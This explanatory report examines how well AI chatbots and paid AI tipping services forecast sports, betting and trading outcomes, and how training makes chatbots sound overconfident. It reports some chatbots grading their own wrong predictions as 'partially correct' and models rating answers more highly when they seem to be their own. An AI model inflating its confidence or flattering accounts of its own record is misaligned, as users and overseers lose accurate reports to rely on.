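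Some of the scores would still look good in an advertisement. Wang and colleagues also had the models make handicap predictions, in which one team starts with an imaginary lead. Claude got 61 of 104 right (58.7%), well above the 52.4% needed to break even at odds of -110. But a tipster who only breaks even in the long run would do at least this well about one time in eight. The test also awarded points rather than money, so the score doesn't show that Claude would have made a profit.

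In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) asked ten assistants to predict the whole tournament before it began. Only GPT-5.5 Thinking picked the eventual champion, Spain. Four chose Brazil, three France and two Argentina. Because the ten picks were spread over four strong teams, one correct pick is poor evidence of skill.

Shianifar and Faiud also compared confidence with accuracy in the 72 group-stage matches. The ten assistants' stated confidence averaged 67%, and they predicted 60% of results correctly. Mistral Medium 3.5 was the most confident, at 73%, but got 60% of results right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate, at 64%, with a confidence of 65%. Overall, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison is rough because each assistant gave its confidence in a particular scoreline, not in the result, and none got more than 14% of scorelines exactly right.

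Confidence can still be useful for comparing one model's forecasts. Schröder and colleagues sorted each model's predictions by stated confidence and found that accuracy rose from 50% in the least confident group to 73% in the most confident. A bettor can therefore learn something when a chatbot is surer about one match than another, but shouldn't treat "80% confident" as an 80% chance of winning. The surer match isn't necessarily a better bet either, because matches that are easy to predict usually have short odds.

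### Trading with AI models

Tests on past prices are a poor guide to how an AI model would trade. A current model tested on prices from March 2020 has already learned how markets moved that month (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Live tests avoid this problem but tend to be short. ThinkAdvisor suggests this may be because they mostly lose money, and adds that many organisers are individuals or start-ups using the tests to launch other products.

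In the best-known live test, Alpha Arena, the research lab Nof1 gave six models the same prompts and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on November 3, 2025. According to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max made $2,232 and DeepSeek made $489. ChatGPT lost $6,267, Gemini lost $5,671, Grok lost $4,531 and Claude lost $3,081.

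ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* names the same two winners but gives different final balances for the four losers. By either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

Trading costs contributed to the losses. Nof1 said that in early runs the models traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. If each trade had been for the full $10,000 and cost 0.1%, Gemini would have paid $2,380 and Claude $380. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, while Claude rarely did.

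Luck could explain Qwen's 22% gain over two weeks. Suppose six traders each put all their money into positions chosen at random, in an asset whose returns have a standard deviation of 60% a year. The standard deviation over two weeks would be about 12%, and there would be about a one-in-six chance that at least one trader would gain 22% or more. Trading with borrowed money would make both a gain of that size and large losses more likely.

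Trading profits also need to be compared with buy-and-hold, the strategy of buying at the start and doing nothing, which can make money when prices are rising. It is the benchmark for a trading test, just as backing every favourite is for a World Cup betting test. *StockBench* (2025) gave models daily prices, company data and news, and had them make trading decisions over several months. Most struggled to beat buy-and-hold, although some showed potential for higher returns or better control of risk.

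*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports better results from live trading in shares and cryptocurrencies, and concludes that AI agents can trade profitably and often beat buy-and-hold. But the results depended heavily on the combination of trading program and model. One program lost 39% trading Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and gained 22% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another gained 40% on the cryptocurrency ether in one set-up but lost money on bitcoin. When a test includes many combinations, some will do well by chance, and an investor has to choose one before knowing which will do well.

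### Forecasting well and beating a price

AI models are much better at forecasting than these betting and trading results might suggest. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

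Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals. A customer who buys forecasts from an AI service can't assume the service would rank among the ten best bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, but a model can match them without beating the market. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market prices they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat those prices.

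A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money if the advantage is too small to cover the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.909 on both teams in a contest, which implies a 50% chance for each once the margin is removed. If one team's true chance is 52% and the forecaster predicts exactly that, the forecast is more accurate than the market's. But a bet on that team still loses 0.7% of the stake on average, and a bet on the other team loses more.

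The mathematics behind the Kelly rule gives a rough idea of how large an advantage a bettor needs. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual result, so lower is better. Grady and colleagues show that, with no margin, a bettor who divides the whole bankroll among the possible results in proportion to their own probabilities gains exactly as much as their log loss improves on the market's. With a margin, the average growth per match becomes

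market's log loss − bettor's log loss − log(1 + margin).

At a margin of 5%, the last term is 0.049. Grok's log loss at the World Cup was 0.004 better than the market's, less than a tenth of what this bettor would need. A bettor who skips most matches needs a smaller overall advantage, because they pay the margin only on the bets they place. They still have to know which matches the bookmaker has priced wrongly, and the models in *KellyBench* were bad at that.

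In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting start-up who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Alexander believes both founders.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the first claim, because at fair prices no betting strategy has more than a one in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If the account is accurate, the system probably found real errors in Kalshi's prices, perhaps in contracts that few people trade. But both founders benefit commercially if people believe them, and Alexander reports what they told him rather than a complete trading record. People whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about them at a conference.

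Newer models may do better than those in these tests. *KellyBench* used models from early 2026 or before, the World Cup assistants date from no later than that summer, and the Alpha Arena results are more than a year old. The professionals' lead on Metaculus shrank from 20 points to almost nothing over a similar period. Grady and colleagues plan to switch to live matches once models start to do well, which would also stop models from profiting by remembering old results.

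## How training and product design make chatbots sound certain

Before Brazil played Norway at the 2026 World Cup, one of the AI assistants that Ding and colleagues tested gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning. In its written explanation, it called Brazil "heavy favorites with superior squad depth". Norway won 2–1. Someone who read only the explanation would have thought Brazil's chance was much higher than 55%.

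A chatbot's tone, the percentage it states and the model's internal probability can all indicate different levels of certainty. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read its internal probability for each option. Users normally see only the generated text, including any stated percentage, which need not match the internal probability.

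*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured these differences with calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, so a perfect score is zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the error was 0.109 using internal probabilities, 0.414 when the model stated a percentage, and 0.451 when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

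### Tests that reward a guess

Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

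Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

Betting has the same structure, and not betting is the equivalent of answering "I don't know". At decimal odds *d*, a bettor loses 1/(*d* − 1) times as much on a losing bet as they would gain on a winning one.

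| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Equivalent decimal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None |
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.909 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.11 |

The middle column shows the bettor's break-even rate. No bookmaker offers the terms in the first row, but most tests use them, and a model that always answers does well on those tests.

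A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5 was right 49% of the time and wrong 44% of the time, and didn't answer the rest. The researchers then had it answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell to 14% and right answers to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, even though it removed about two thirds of the errors.

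Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more often, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

The claim that these tests make chatbots guess in everyday use is an argument about developers' incentives, not a measured effect. It also fits forecasting imperfectly, because the honest response to an uncertain question about a match is usually to give a probability, not to decline to answer. But a test that counts only correct picks gives no credit for an honest estimate of 45% either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions are inherently unanswerable, and nobody can know the result of tomorrow's match, so more capable models won't remove the problem.

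Guessing can also affect the reasons a chatbot gives for a tip. Kalai and colleagues show that models tend to make up answers about facts that appear only once in their training data, such as an obscure person's birthday, but rarely get a country's capital wrong. A made-up statistic about a little-known player may sound as certain as a true one about a star.

### How preference training favours confidence

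After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this bias. The bias could be especially strong for forecasts, because someone comparing two match previews before kick-off has no result to check them against.

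Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on two copies of each answer, one with a random confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a random score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave the better of two different answers a low confidence and the worse one a high confidence, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the confidence scores.

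Leng and colleagues also compared two chatbots with earlier versions of the same models that had not yet gone through preference training. On common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, but the chatbots gave mostly high ones.

Developers can correct this bias. One of the methods that Leng and colleagues tested changes the reward to

*r* = *a* + *w*(*a* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5),

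where *a* is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, *m* is a running average of past scores, *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *w* sets the strength of the correction. If an answer is better than average, the chatbot earns more by stating high confidence. If it is worse than average, the chatbot earns more by stating low confidence. Another method retrains the reward model itself. On a set of maths problems, it cut one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

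These experiments used small open models, and companies rarely publish the reward models behind their commercial chatbots. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those reward models have the same bias, or whether the companies have corrected it.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, this training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of calibration error.

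The researchers then showed the models possible answers and asked how likely each was to be right. Sometimes the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and sometimes as part of the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the same answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the gap was 35 points for one model and less than 2 for another.

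Asking a chatbot to double-check its own tip may therefore produce an inflated figure. A bettor might get a less inflated one by starting a new conversation and presenting the tip as their own idea. But the study used quiz questions, so it doesn't show that this works for forecasts.

Chatbots can also grade their past forecasts too generously. Ding and colleagues told each assistant the score after every match and asked it to assess its prediction. Gemini labelled 86% of its wrong picks "incorrect", but ChatGPT gave that label to only 36% of its wrong picks and called another 55% "partially correct". Customers who want to know a chatbot's record are better off counting the results themselves.

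### What product instructions can change

A company that builds a tipping service on a general chatbot can give it hidden instructions about its role and the format of its answers. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 answer science questions in different roles. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was similar. Telling a chatbot to act as an expert betting analyst could have the same effect.

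The accuracy of a chatbot's stated confidence also depends on how the product prompts for it. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an answer and its confidence together, its calibration error on expert-level physics questions was 43 percentage points. When they asked it separately to estimate how many of ten such questions it could answer correctly, the error was 21 points.

Many tipping products show a single pick for each match. Suppose a model gives the home win a 45% chance, the draw 28% and the away win 27%. The tip "home win" is more likely to lose than win, but a customer who sees only the pick can't tell. Asking a model for a pick doesn't necessarily make its forecast worse. Schröder and colleagues asked models for a predicted score first in half of their tests and for probabilities first in the other half, and the Brier scores differed by less than 0.001.

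A product that promises a tip for every match also prevents the model from abstaining. Ding and colleagues told their AI assistants not to refuse but allowed them to bet nothing, and ChatGPT skipped almost half of the matches.

A fantasy sports service might project a player's points as a range instead of a single number, but that range can still be too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, with ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning didn't consistently help. The researchers then measured how far the models' estimates missed on some of the questions and used those errors to widen the ranges on the rest. This brought most results close to 95%. A fantasy service with records of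 its past projections could make the same correction.

### Overconfidence on prediction-market questions

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether models are overconfident about future events. The test, KalshiBench, used 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, including 83 about sport and 55 about politics. All were settled after October 1, 2025, by which time the models' training data had ended. Nel gave each model the question and the rules for settling it, but no market price, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The prompt told the model to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

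| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 0.339 |

The answer was "yes" to 40% of the questions, so a forecaster who gave every question a 40% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.24, and only Claude did better than that.

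The calibration errors and Brier scores probably make the other four models look worse than they were. The models were instructed to give their confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answered "no" should usually have given a figure below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once. Its figures were almost certainly its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, and the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have done the same on many questions, while Claude mostly followed the instruction.

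If the figures express confidence in the chosen answer, Nel's published averages imply Brier scores of about 0.22 for DeepSeek, 0.235 for Kimi, 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Qwen. DeepSeek and Kimi would then also beat the 40% forecast. Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning harms calibration also looks weak, because it relies on GPT-5.2's error of 0.395.

This problem does not undermine the evidence of overconfidence, because the average confidence in the table already refers to the chosen answer. That average was higher than accuracy for all five models, by between 4.5 percentage points (Claude) and 16 points (Qwen).

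Accuracy also depended on the subject. Claude was right on 76% of the sports questions, compared with 65% for always answering "no". On the 11 cryptocurrency questions, it was right on only 36%, compared with 73% for always answering "no", but with so few questions, that result may be bad luck.

### Why the football tests found less overconfidence

Ding and colleagues tested four assistants on the 2026 World Cup and found them underconfident. The assistants' top picks won more often than their stated probabilities implied, with calibration errors from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. An earlier version of Claude had almost the same calibration error on KalshiBench, but it was overconfident. Calibration error measures the size of the gap, not its direction. Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

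The type of question may explain part of the difference. Football matches all take the same form, so a model can learn from years of results how often favourites win and how often teams draw. Kalshi's questions range from elections to company news, so past frequencies are harder to find.

The assistants could also look up the betting odds. Their probabilities for one team to win correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. A model that repeats well-calibrated odds will be well calibrated even if it is poor at judging its own knowledge. But looking up odds can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts that Schröder and colleagues collected with web search off were also broadly calibrated. The researchers averaged seven models' probabilities before checking calibration, which could have hidden overconfidence in individual models.

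Luck also affected the results. Favourites won unusually often at this World Cup, so a forecaster who copied the odds exactly would have looked underconfident. With only 104 picks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration error of about 0.08 by chance if the picks fell into five equal groups. Gemini's error of 0.068 is therefore no evidence of bias, and Claude's 0.116 is weak evidence.

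A chatbot's stated probability may thus be reasonable for a major football match with well-publicised odds. It is less trustworthy where the model has no price to copy and few similar cases to learn from. The football tests also scored only the numbers, so they don't show whether the accompanying text was as cautious as the numbers.

### How wording and length affect users' trust

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

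A long answer can create trust without claiming certainty. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the wording to match the model's internal confidence reduced the problem. A long match preview could therefore make a tip seem more reliable without improving it, although neither of the paper's experiments involved betting.

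Outsiders don't know whether companies that sell AI tips tune their products to sound confident. A company could show some customers hedged tips and others confident ones, then keep whichever version sold more subscriptions. A confident tone doesn't prove that a company has done this, because the general chatbot a product is built on may already sound that way.

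## Subscription services that sell AI picks for betting and fantasy sports

Bettors can buy AI tips through phone apps and websites for $6.99 to $299 a month. Several sellers use a statistical model to make the forecast and a chatbot to explain it. They differ more in what they publish about their results. Some give no figures, one advertises an 80% win rate, and one lists which of its tools lose money.

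### Four products and their claims

MonsterGPT, a chatbot from the website Monster.bet, costs $77 a month. According to *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, it gathers sports data from across the web while a proprietary algorithm predicts winners. It also keeps a history of the customer's bets and adapts its analysis to their strategy. Monster.bet's *Best Picks Available* advertises a "proven winning record including multiple 1000x parlay winners". A parlay is a single bet on several outcomes that pays only if all of them happen.

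Winning parlays of that size prove very little. Eleven bets at odds of 1.909 combine into a parlay that pays more than 1,200 times the stake. If each bet has an even chance, the parlay wins once in 2,048 attempts on average. If 10,000 customers each put $1 on such a parlay, about five would win, and the seller could advertise those wins. Together, the customers would lose about 40% of the money they bet. Monster.bet does not say how many of its parlays lost.

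Rithmm sells projections for games and individual players. Its models account for performance, injuries and playing conditions, and customers can build their own versions by choosing which factors matter. The basic plan costs $29.99 a month. The $49.99 and $99.99 plans include Scout, a chatbot that answers questions using the company's models instead of the open internet. In its launch announcement, Rithmm said customers would see a recommended pick, a predicted score, a win probability and an edge for every game.

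Rithmm promises in its App Store listing that Scout "never oversells" and will tell users when the numbers don't support a bet. The listing gives no win rate or profit figure for the company's own models. It includes a disclaimer that the outputs are "projections, not guarantees" and that past performance doesn't predict future results.

Micom Tech claims that *BetGPT*, its Romanian-run football app, is "consistently achieving an 80% win rate", though it concedes that it can't guarantee 100% accuracy. The app uses one of OpenAI's GPT models, which Micom Tech says it trained on more than two million past matches. The inputs include each team's last 25 matches, the last ten meetings between the two teams, the distance the away team has travelled and the width of the pitch. Monthly plans cost between $6.99 and $39.99, and lifetime access costs $99.99.

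The listing gives no odds for those winners. At odds of 1.25, an 80% win rate only breaks even. At odds of 1.909, a bettor with that win rate who staked a tenth of their bankroll each time would turn $100 into about $12,800 over 100 bets. A seller who could do that would not need to sell lifetime access to the tips for $99.99.

A seller could get 80% of its picks right with no skill. One of BetGPT's markets is whether a match will have more or fewer than 3.5 goals. In a league that averages 2.3 goals a match, the standard formula for football scores (the Poisson distribution) gives an 80% chance of three goals or fewer, so tipping "under 3.5 goals" in every match would win about 80% of the time. Bookmakers know this, so they offer odds of 1.25 or less on that bet.

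TabTab's *AI Sports Picks* promises "highly accurate predictions" from algorithms that consider everything from player performance to the weather, plus chatbots that answer betting questions. Its App Store listing doesn't give a track record, explain how the algorithms work or warn that bets can lose. The app costs $9.99 a week, $24.99 a month or $249 a year, so a year on the weekly plan costs about $519.

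### VICE's week of AI tips

For VICE's *Can AI Help You Make Money Sports Betting?*, a reporter in Britain spent a week betting on AI recommendations. He started with £100 and finished £80 up.

He began with ChatGPT, which suggested that Manchester City would beat Chelsea and that both teams would score. His £5 bet at odds of 3.5 won about £12. The chatbot also recommended betting on Josh Koroma to score in a Portsmouth match, although Koroma hadn't played for the club since 2023. Stuart Simms, whose company owns the odds comparison site Oddschecker, told the reporter that ChatGPT takes a consensus view of the betting market, which is little help to someone looking for an edge. The World Cup tests support his claim, since the assistants' probabilities closely followed the market's.

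The reporter then moved to specialist services. Most of his profit came from DeepBetting, a French start-up that offers a couple of free football tips a day and charges €29.99 a month for the rest. Its first tip was a bet on Genoa to beat Monza, with the stake returned if the match was drawn. The bookmaker's odds of 1.49 implied a 67% chance, and DeepBetting gave it 75%. Genoa won, as did the other 12 DeepBetting tips the reporter backed.

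Thirteen winners out of 13 is an unusual result even for a good tipster. If every bet had been like the one on Genoa, a run like this would happen about one time in 42 using DeepBetting's probability and one time in 180 using the bookmaker's. The run is therefore mild evidence for DeepBetting, but it would be weaker if the other tips were on heavier favourites, since bets with an 85% chance of winning would produce 13 straight winners about one time in eight. DeepBetting also recommended Inter Milan against Fiorentina, but the reporter happened not to bet on that match, which Inter lost 3–0.

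DeepBetting's 75% also implied a very large edge. Leaving aside draws, a bet at odds of 1.49 with a 75% chance of winning has an expected profit of almost 12% of the stake. The two American sellers the reporter interviewed claimed much less.

One was Ricky Gold, who founded JuiceReel. Customers connect their betting accounts to the app, and a bot trained on everyone's bets produces two tips a day. Gold said the bot had won a little over 54% of its bets and had been profitable for about 18 months. The other founder runs Leans.ai, which costs $299 a month for five tips a day. He uses the alias Steve Westfield because he worries about angry customers finding him if the algorithm fails. He called the service "kind of a boring product" that wins just over the 52.4% needed to break even.

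The tips from JuiceReel and Leans.ai had mixed results, and the reporter's British bookmakers didn't offer some of the American college basketball games. He also raised his stakes on the final Sunday, when nearly all his bets won, so his £80 profit depended partly on when he bet most. After the early wins he asked his editor for another week, and the editor asked whether he felt out of control.

### How many tips it takes to judge a seller

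A fair test of a tipster should usually fail one who only breaks even and usually pass one with skill. If the test passes a break-even tipster 5% of the time and a skilled one 80% of the time, the number of bets required at odds of 1.909 depends heavily on how good the skilled tipster is.

| True win rate | Bets needed | Time at five tips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 260 | Less than two months |
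| 56% | 1,200 | Eight months |
| 54% | 5,900 | More than three years |
| 53% | 40,000 | About 22 years |

The sellers with the most believable claims are therefore the hardest to check. JuiceReel's two tips a day would have come to about 1,100 in 18 months. If all of them were at odds of 1.909, a tipster who only breaks even in the long run would still win at least 54% of them about one time in seven. Leans.ai's founder asked the reporter to judge his service over a season, but that is far too short to tell a tipster who wins 53% of bets from one who breaks even.

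Free trials are even shorter. Rithmm's lasts seven days for new customers. In a week, a break-even tipster who gives five tips a day has about a 23% chance of getting at least 60% of them right (21 of 35).

Even a claim based on a long record can be meaningless. Crystl Labs' *Over 983 Games, CrystlQuant Named More Winners Than the Market* (2026) compares the company's free, advertising-funded AI forecaster with the betting favourite. CrystlQuant picked 632 winners to the market's 629. The comparison is more open than most, because Crystl Labs publishes every forecast before the game and includes college football, where its forecaster trailed the market by three. But CrystlQuant and the market picked the same team in most games, so the overall difference of three wins comes only from the games where they disagreed.

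The sport-by-sport results show at least nine games in which only one of the two forecasts was right. If there were exactly nine, CrystlQuant was right in six and wrong in three, and coin tosses would do at least that well a quarter of the time. With more disagreements, a lead of three would be even more likely to happen by luck. Crystl Labs still tells readers that it finished ahead of "the best forecaster in sports".

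### Picking winners after the event

Luck matters more when customers choose among many sellers. If 100 services with no skill each make 100 tips with an even chance of winning, about three will get 60 or more right, and there is a 94% chance that at least one will. A customer who looks for the best record will find those services first. About 50 of each service's next 100 tips will win, which at odds of 1.909 means losing 4.5% of the stakes.

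BettingPros, an app from the fantasy advice company FantasyPros, offers picks from 150 experts and lets customers follow the highest-ranked ones. If none of the 150 had any skill, about four would still have won at least 60 of their last 100 even-chance bets. Some of the experts may be skilled, but customers can't tell which ones from a high ranking.

Someone comparing today's services also sees only the ones that survived, so the average record looks better than the average customer's experience was. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* mentions a service called WagerGPT that failed because of inflated promises.

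The same problem affects statistics about athletes. Rithmm shows how often a player has beaten a given line, such as 20.5 points in a basketball game, over the last five, ten and 20 games. A player with an even chance of beating the line in each game has about a 3% chance of beating it five games in a row. On an evening with 200 such lines, about six players will have a perfect five-game record by luck. An app that sorts players by recent hit rate puts those six at the top.

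### Deleted losers, vanished odds and back-tests

Proofing prevents tipsters from raising their win rate by deleting losing tips. A tipster with 50 winners and 50 losers who deletes 17 of the losers is left with 50 winners from 83 tips, or about 60%. A customer who arrives later sees only real results, in a list that looks complete.

Results based on odds that are no longer available are harder to spot, because the seller may not be hiding anything. If the seller records odds that one bookmaker offered for a few minutes, the published profit is higher than most customers could have earned. Megan Lanham, who runs Rithmm, explains on the Business of Betting Podcast's *Megan Lanham from Rithmm* (2026) that the company's model has to keep recalculating as odds move and teams announce who won't play. A projection that a customer reads in the morning may no longer apply in the evening.

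Turtle +EV Labs charges $149 a month for sports models and odds tools. Its *Performance Record, All Picks, Wins & Losses* (2026) lists results for ten of the models. The company's sportsbook picks won 51.1% of 15,932 bets, for a profit of 0.7%. The company states that it used the best odds across all bookmakers and that a customer with one bookmaker would do worse.

Those figures imply average odds of about 1.97. If a customer's bookmaker typically offered 1.91, the same picks would lose 2.4%. Even at the best odds, the 0.7% profit could easily be luck, and a customer would have to stake about $21,000 a month at that rate to recover the fee.

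Back-tests, which apply a strategy to past events, also produce flattering records. If a seller tests 500 worthless betting rules on 400 past games, where each pick has an even chance of winning, the best rule will typically show about 58% winners. A careful seller would then test that rule on games not used in the search instead of advertising the 58%.

Customers can make the same mistake on their own. Business of Betting Podcast lists among Rithmm's distinguishing features that customers can build and back-test models and copy successful ones from a community leaderboard. The app's store description, copied in AppGoblin's *Rithmm*, also promotes "Smart Signals", which highlight patterns where the company's model has consistently done well. A pattern chosen for its past success will usually do worse in future, because part of that success was luck. How much worse depends on how many patterns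 the company tried, and the description doesn't give that number.

The largest record from Turtle +EV Labs covers 68,549 picks on individual players, mainly for daily fantasy contests. The picks won 56.5% of the time, for a profit of 5.8%. The company labels this result "in-sample", which normally means that a model was tested on the same data used to build it. The record is too large for luck to explain the result, but its size doesn't correct for testing a model on data it has already used.

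Turtle +EV Labs is unusually frank about its failures. It reports that its home run model lost 13% and was overconfident at long odds. Its pitcher strikeout model lost 5% and did worse on picks where it calculated a bigger edge. A customer who bet more on that model's most confident picks would have lost more than one who bet the same amount on every pick.

Another of the company's tools, for prediction markets, won 54.7% of 11,886 simulated bets but lost 3.77%, because at the prices involved it needed to win 57.9% to break even after fees. A record can also be wrong by accident, even when the seller counts every loss. Customers may previously have seen a better figure for this tool, which Turtle +EV Labs attributes to long-shot bets that the tool no longer shows and to picks logged after games had started, before the company fixed a clock error in July 2026.

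Turtle +EV Labs puts a total of 131,799 graded picks at the top of its results page. That total includes the 11,886 simulated bets, picks from tools that lose money, and 17,820 arbitrage opportunities, in which a bettor backs every side at different bookmakers to lock in a profit. The company explains further down the page that the total is not a count of recommendations to customers.

### What a subscriber must stake to recover the fee

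A tipster who wins 56% of bets at odds of 1.909 earns followers $6.90 for every $100 staked, so a customer paying $77 a month must stake about $1,115 a month to recover the fee. If the tipster wins 54% of bets, the customer must stake more than twice as much.

| Service | Monthly fee | Monthly stakes needed at 56% | Monthly stakes needed at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sports Picks | $24.99 | $360 | $810 |
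| Rithmm, basic plan | $29.99 | $430 | $970 |
| MonsterGPT | $77 | $1,115 | $2,490 |
| Leans.ai | $299 | $4,330 | $9,670 |

These win rates are examples, not estimates of what the four services achieve. At 52.4% or below, no amount of betting recovers a fee.

Leans.ai's founder described a win rate just above break-even. At a 53% win rate, a subscriber would need to stake about $25,300 a month, or $169 on each of 150 tips, just to cover the subscription fee. The Kelly rule would justify stakes of that size only with a bankroll of about $13,000. A customer with $1,000 would have to either stake far too much or lose money to the fee.

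### Fantasy projections and start-or-sit advice

Fantasy managers have to choose between uncertain options, though they don't need to beat a bookmaker's odds. In a season-long league, a manager has more players than places in the weekly line-up and must decide whom to start and whom to leave out, or "sit". To guide this choice, apps usually project how many fantasy points each player will score.

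A projection can be accurate on average and still miss badly in most weeks. *Optimizing the expected maximum of two linear functions* (2021) compared 11,785 projections from the data company FantasyData with the points American football players scored from 2014 to 2017. The average error was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.211 to 0.071 points. The interval's width implies that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 7.8 points.

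With errors of that size, two players with similar projections have nearly equal chances of outscoring each other. If one is projected at 14.2 points and the other at 13.8, each with a standard deviation of 7, the first will outscore the second about 52% of the time. (The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 7√2, or 9.9 points.) An app that labels the first "start" and the second "sit" makes a nearly even chance look like a clear answer. Starting the first player is still the better choice, but the projections would have to differ by about 2.5 points to give a manager a 60% chance of choosing the higher scorer, and by 6.7 points for a 75% chance.

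A projection alone doesn't show how much a player's scores vary. According to RotoBaller, Amari Cooper and D.J. Moore both averaged 15.5 fantasy points a game in 2019, but the standard deviation of Cooper's weekly scores was 11.6 points and Moore's was 5.8. If their scores followed a normal distribution, Cooper would reach 25 points 21% of the time and Moore 5%. Moore would reach at least 8 points 90% of the time, compared with 74% for Cooper. Cooper is therefore the better choice for a manager who needs a big score to catch an opponent, and Moore is better for one who is protecting a lead.

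*Deep Artificial Intelligence for Fantasy Football Language Understanding* (Baughman, Morales and colleagues, 2021) describes a fantasy football tool that ESPN and IBM built, in its version for the 2018 season. The system processed news stories, podcasts and videos from more than 50,000 sources. Neural networks used that material to estimate whether a player would score far above his projection (a "boom"), score far below it (a "bust"), play despite a hidden injury or play a meaningful part in the game. Regression models then combined those estimates with ESPN's statistics to project the player's score.

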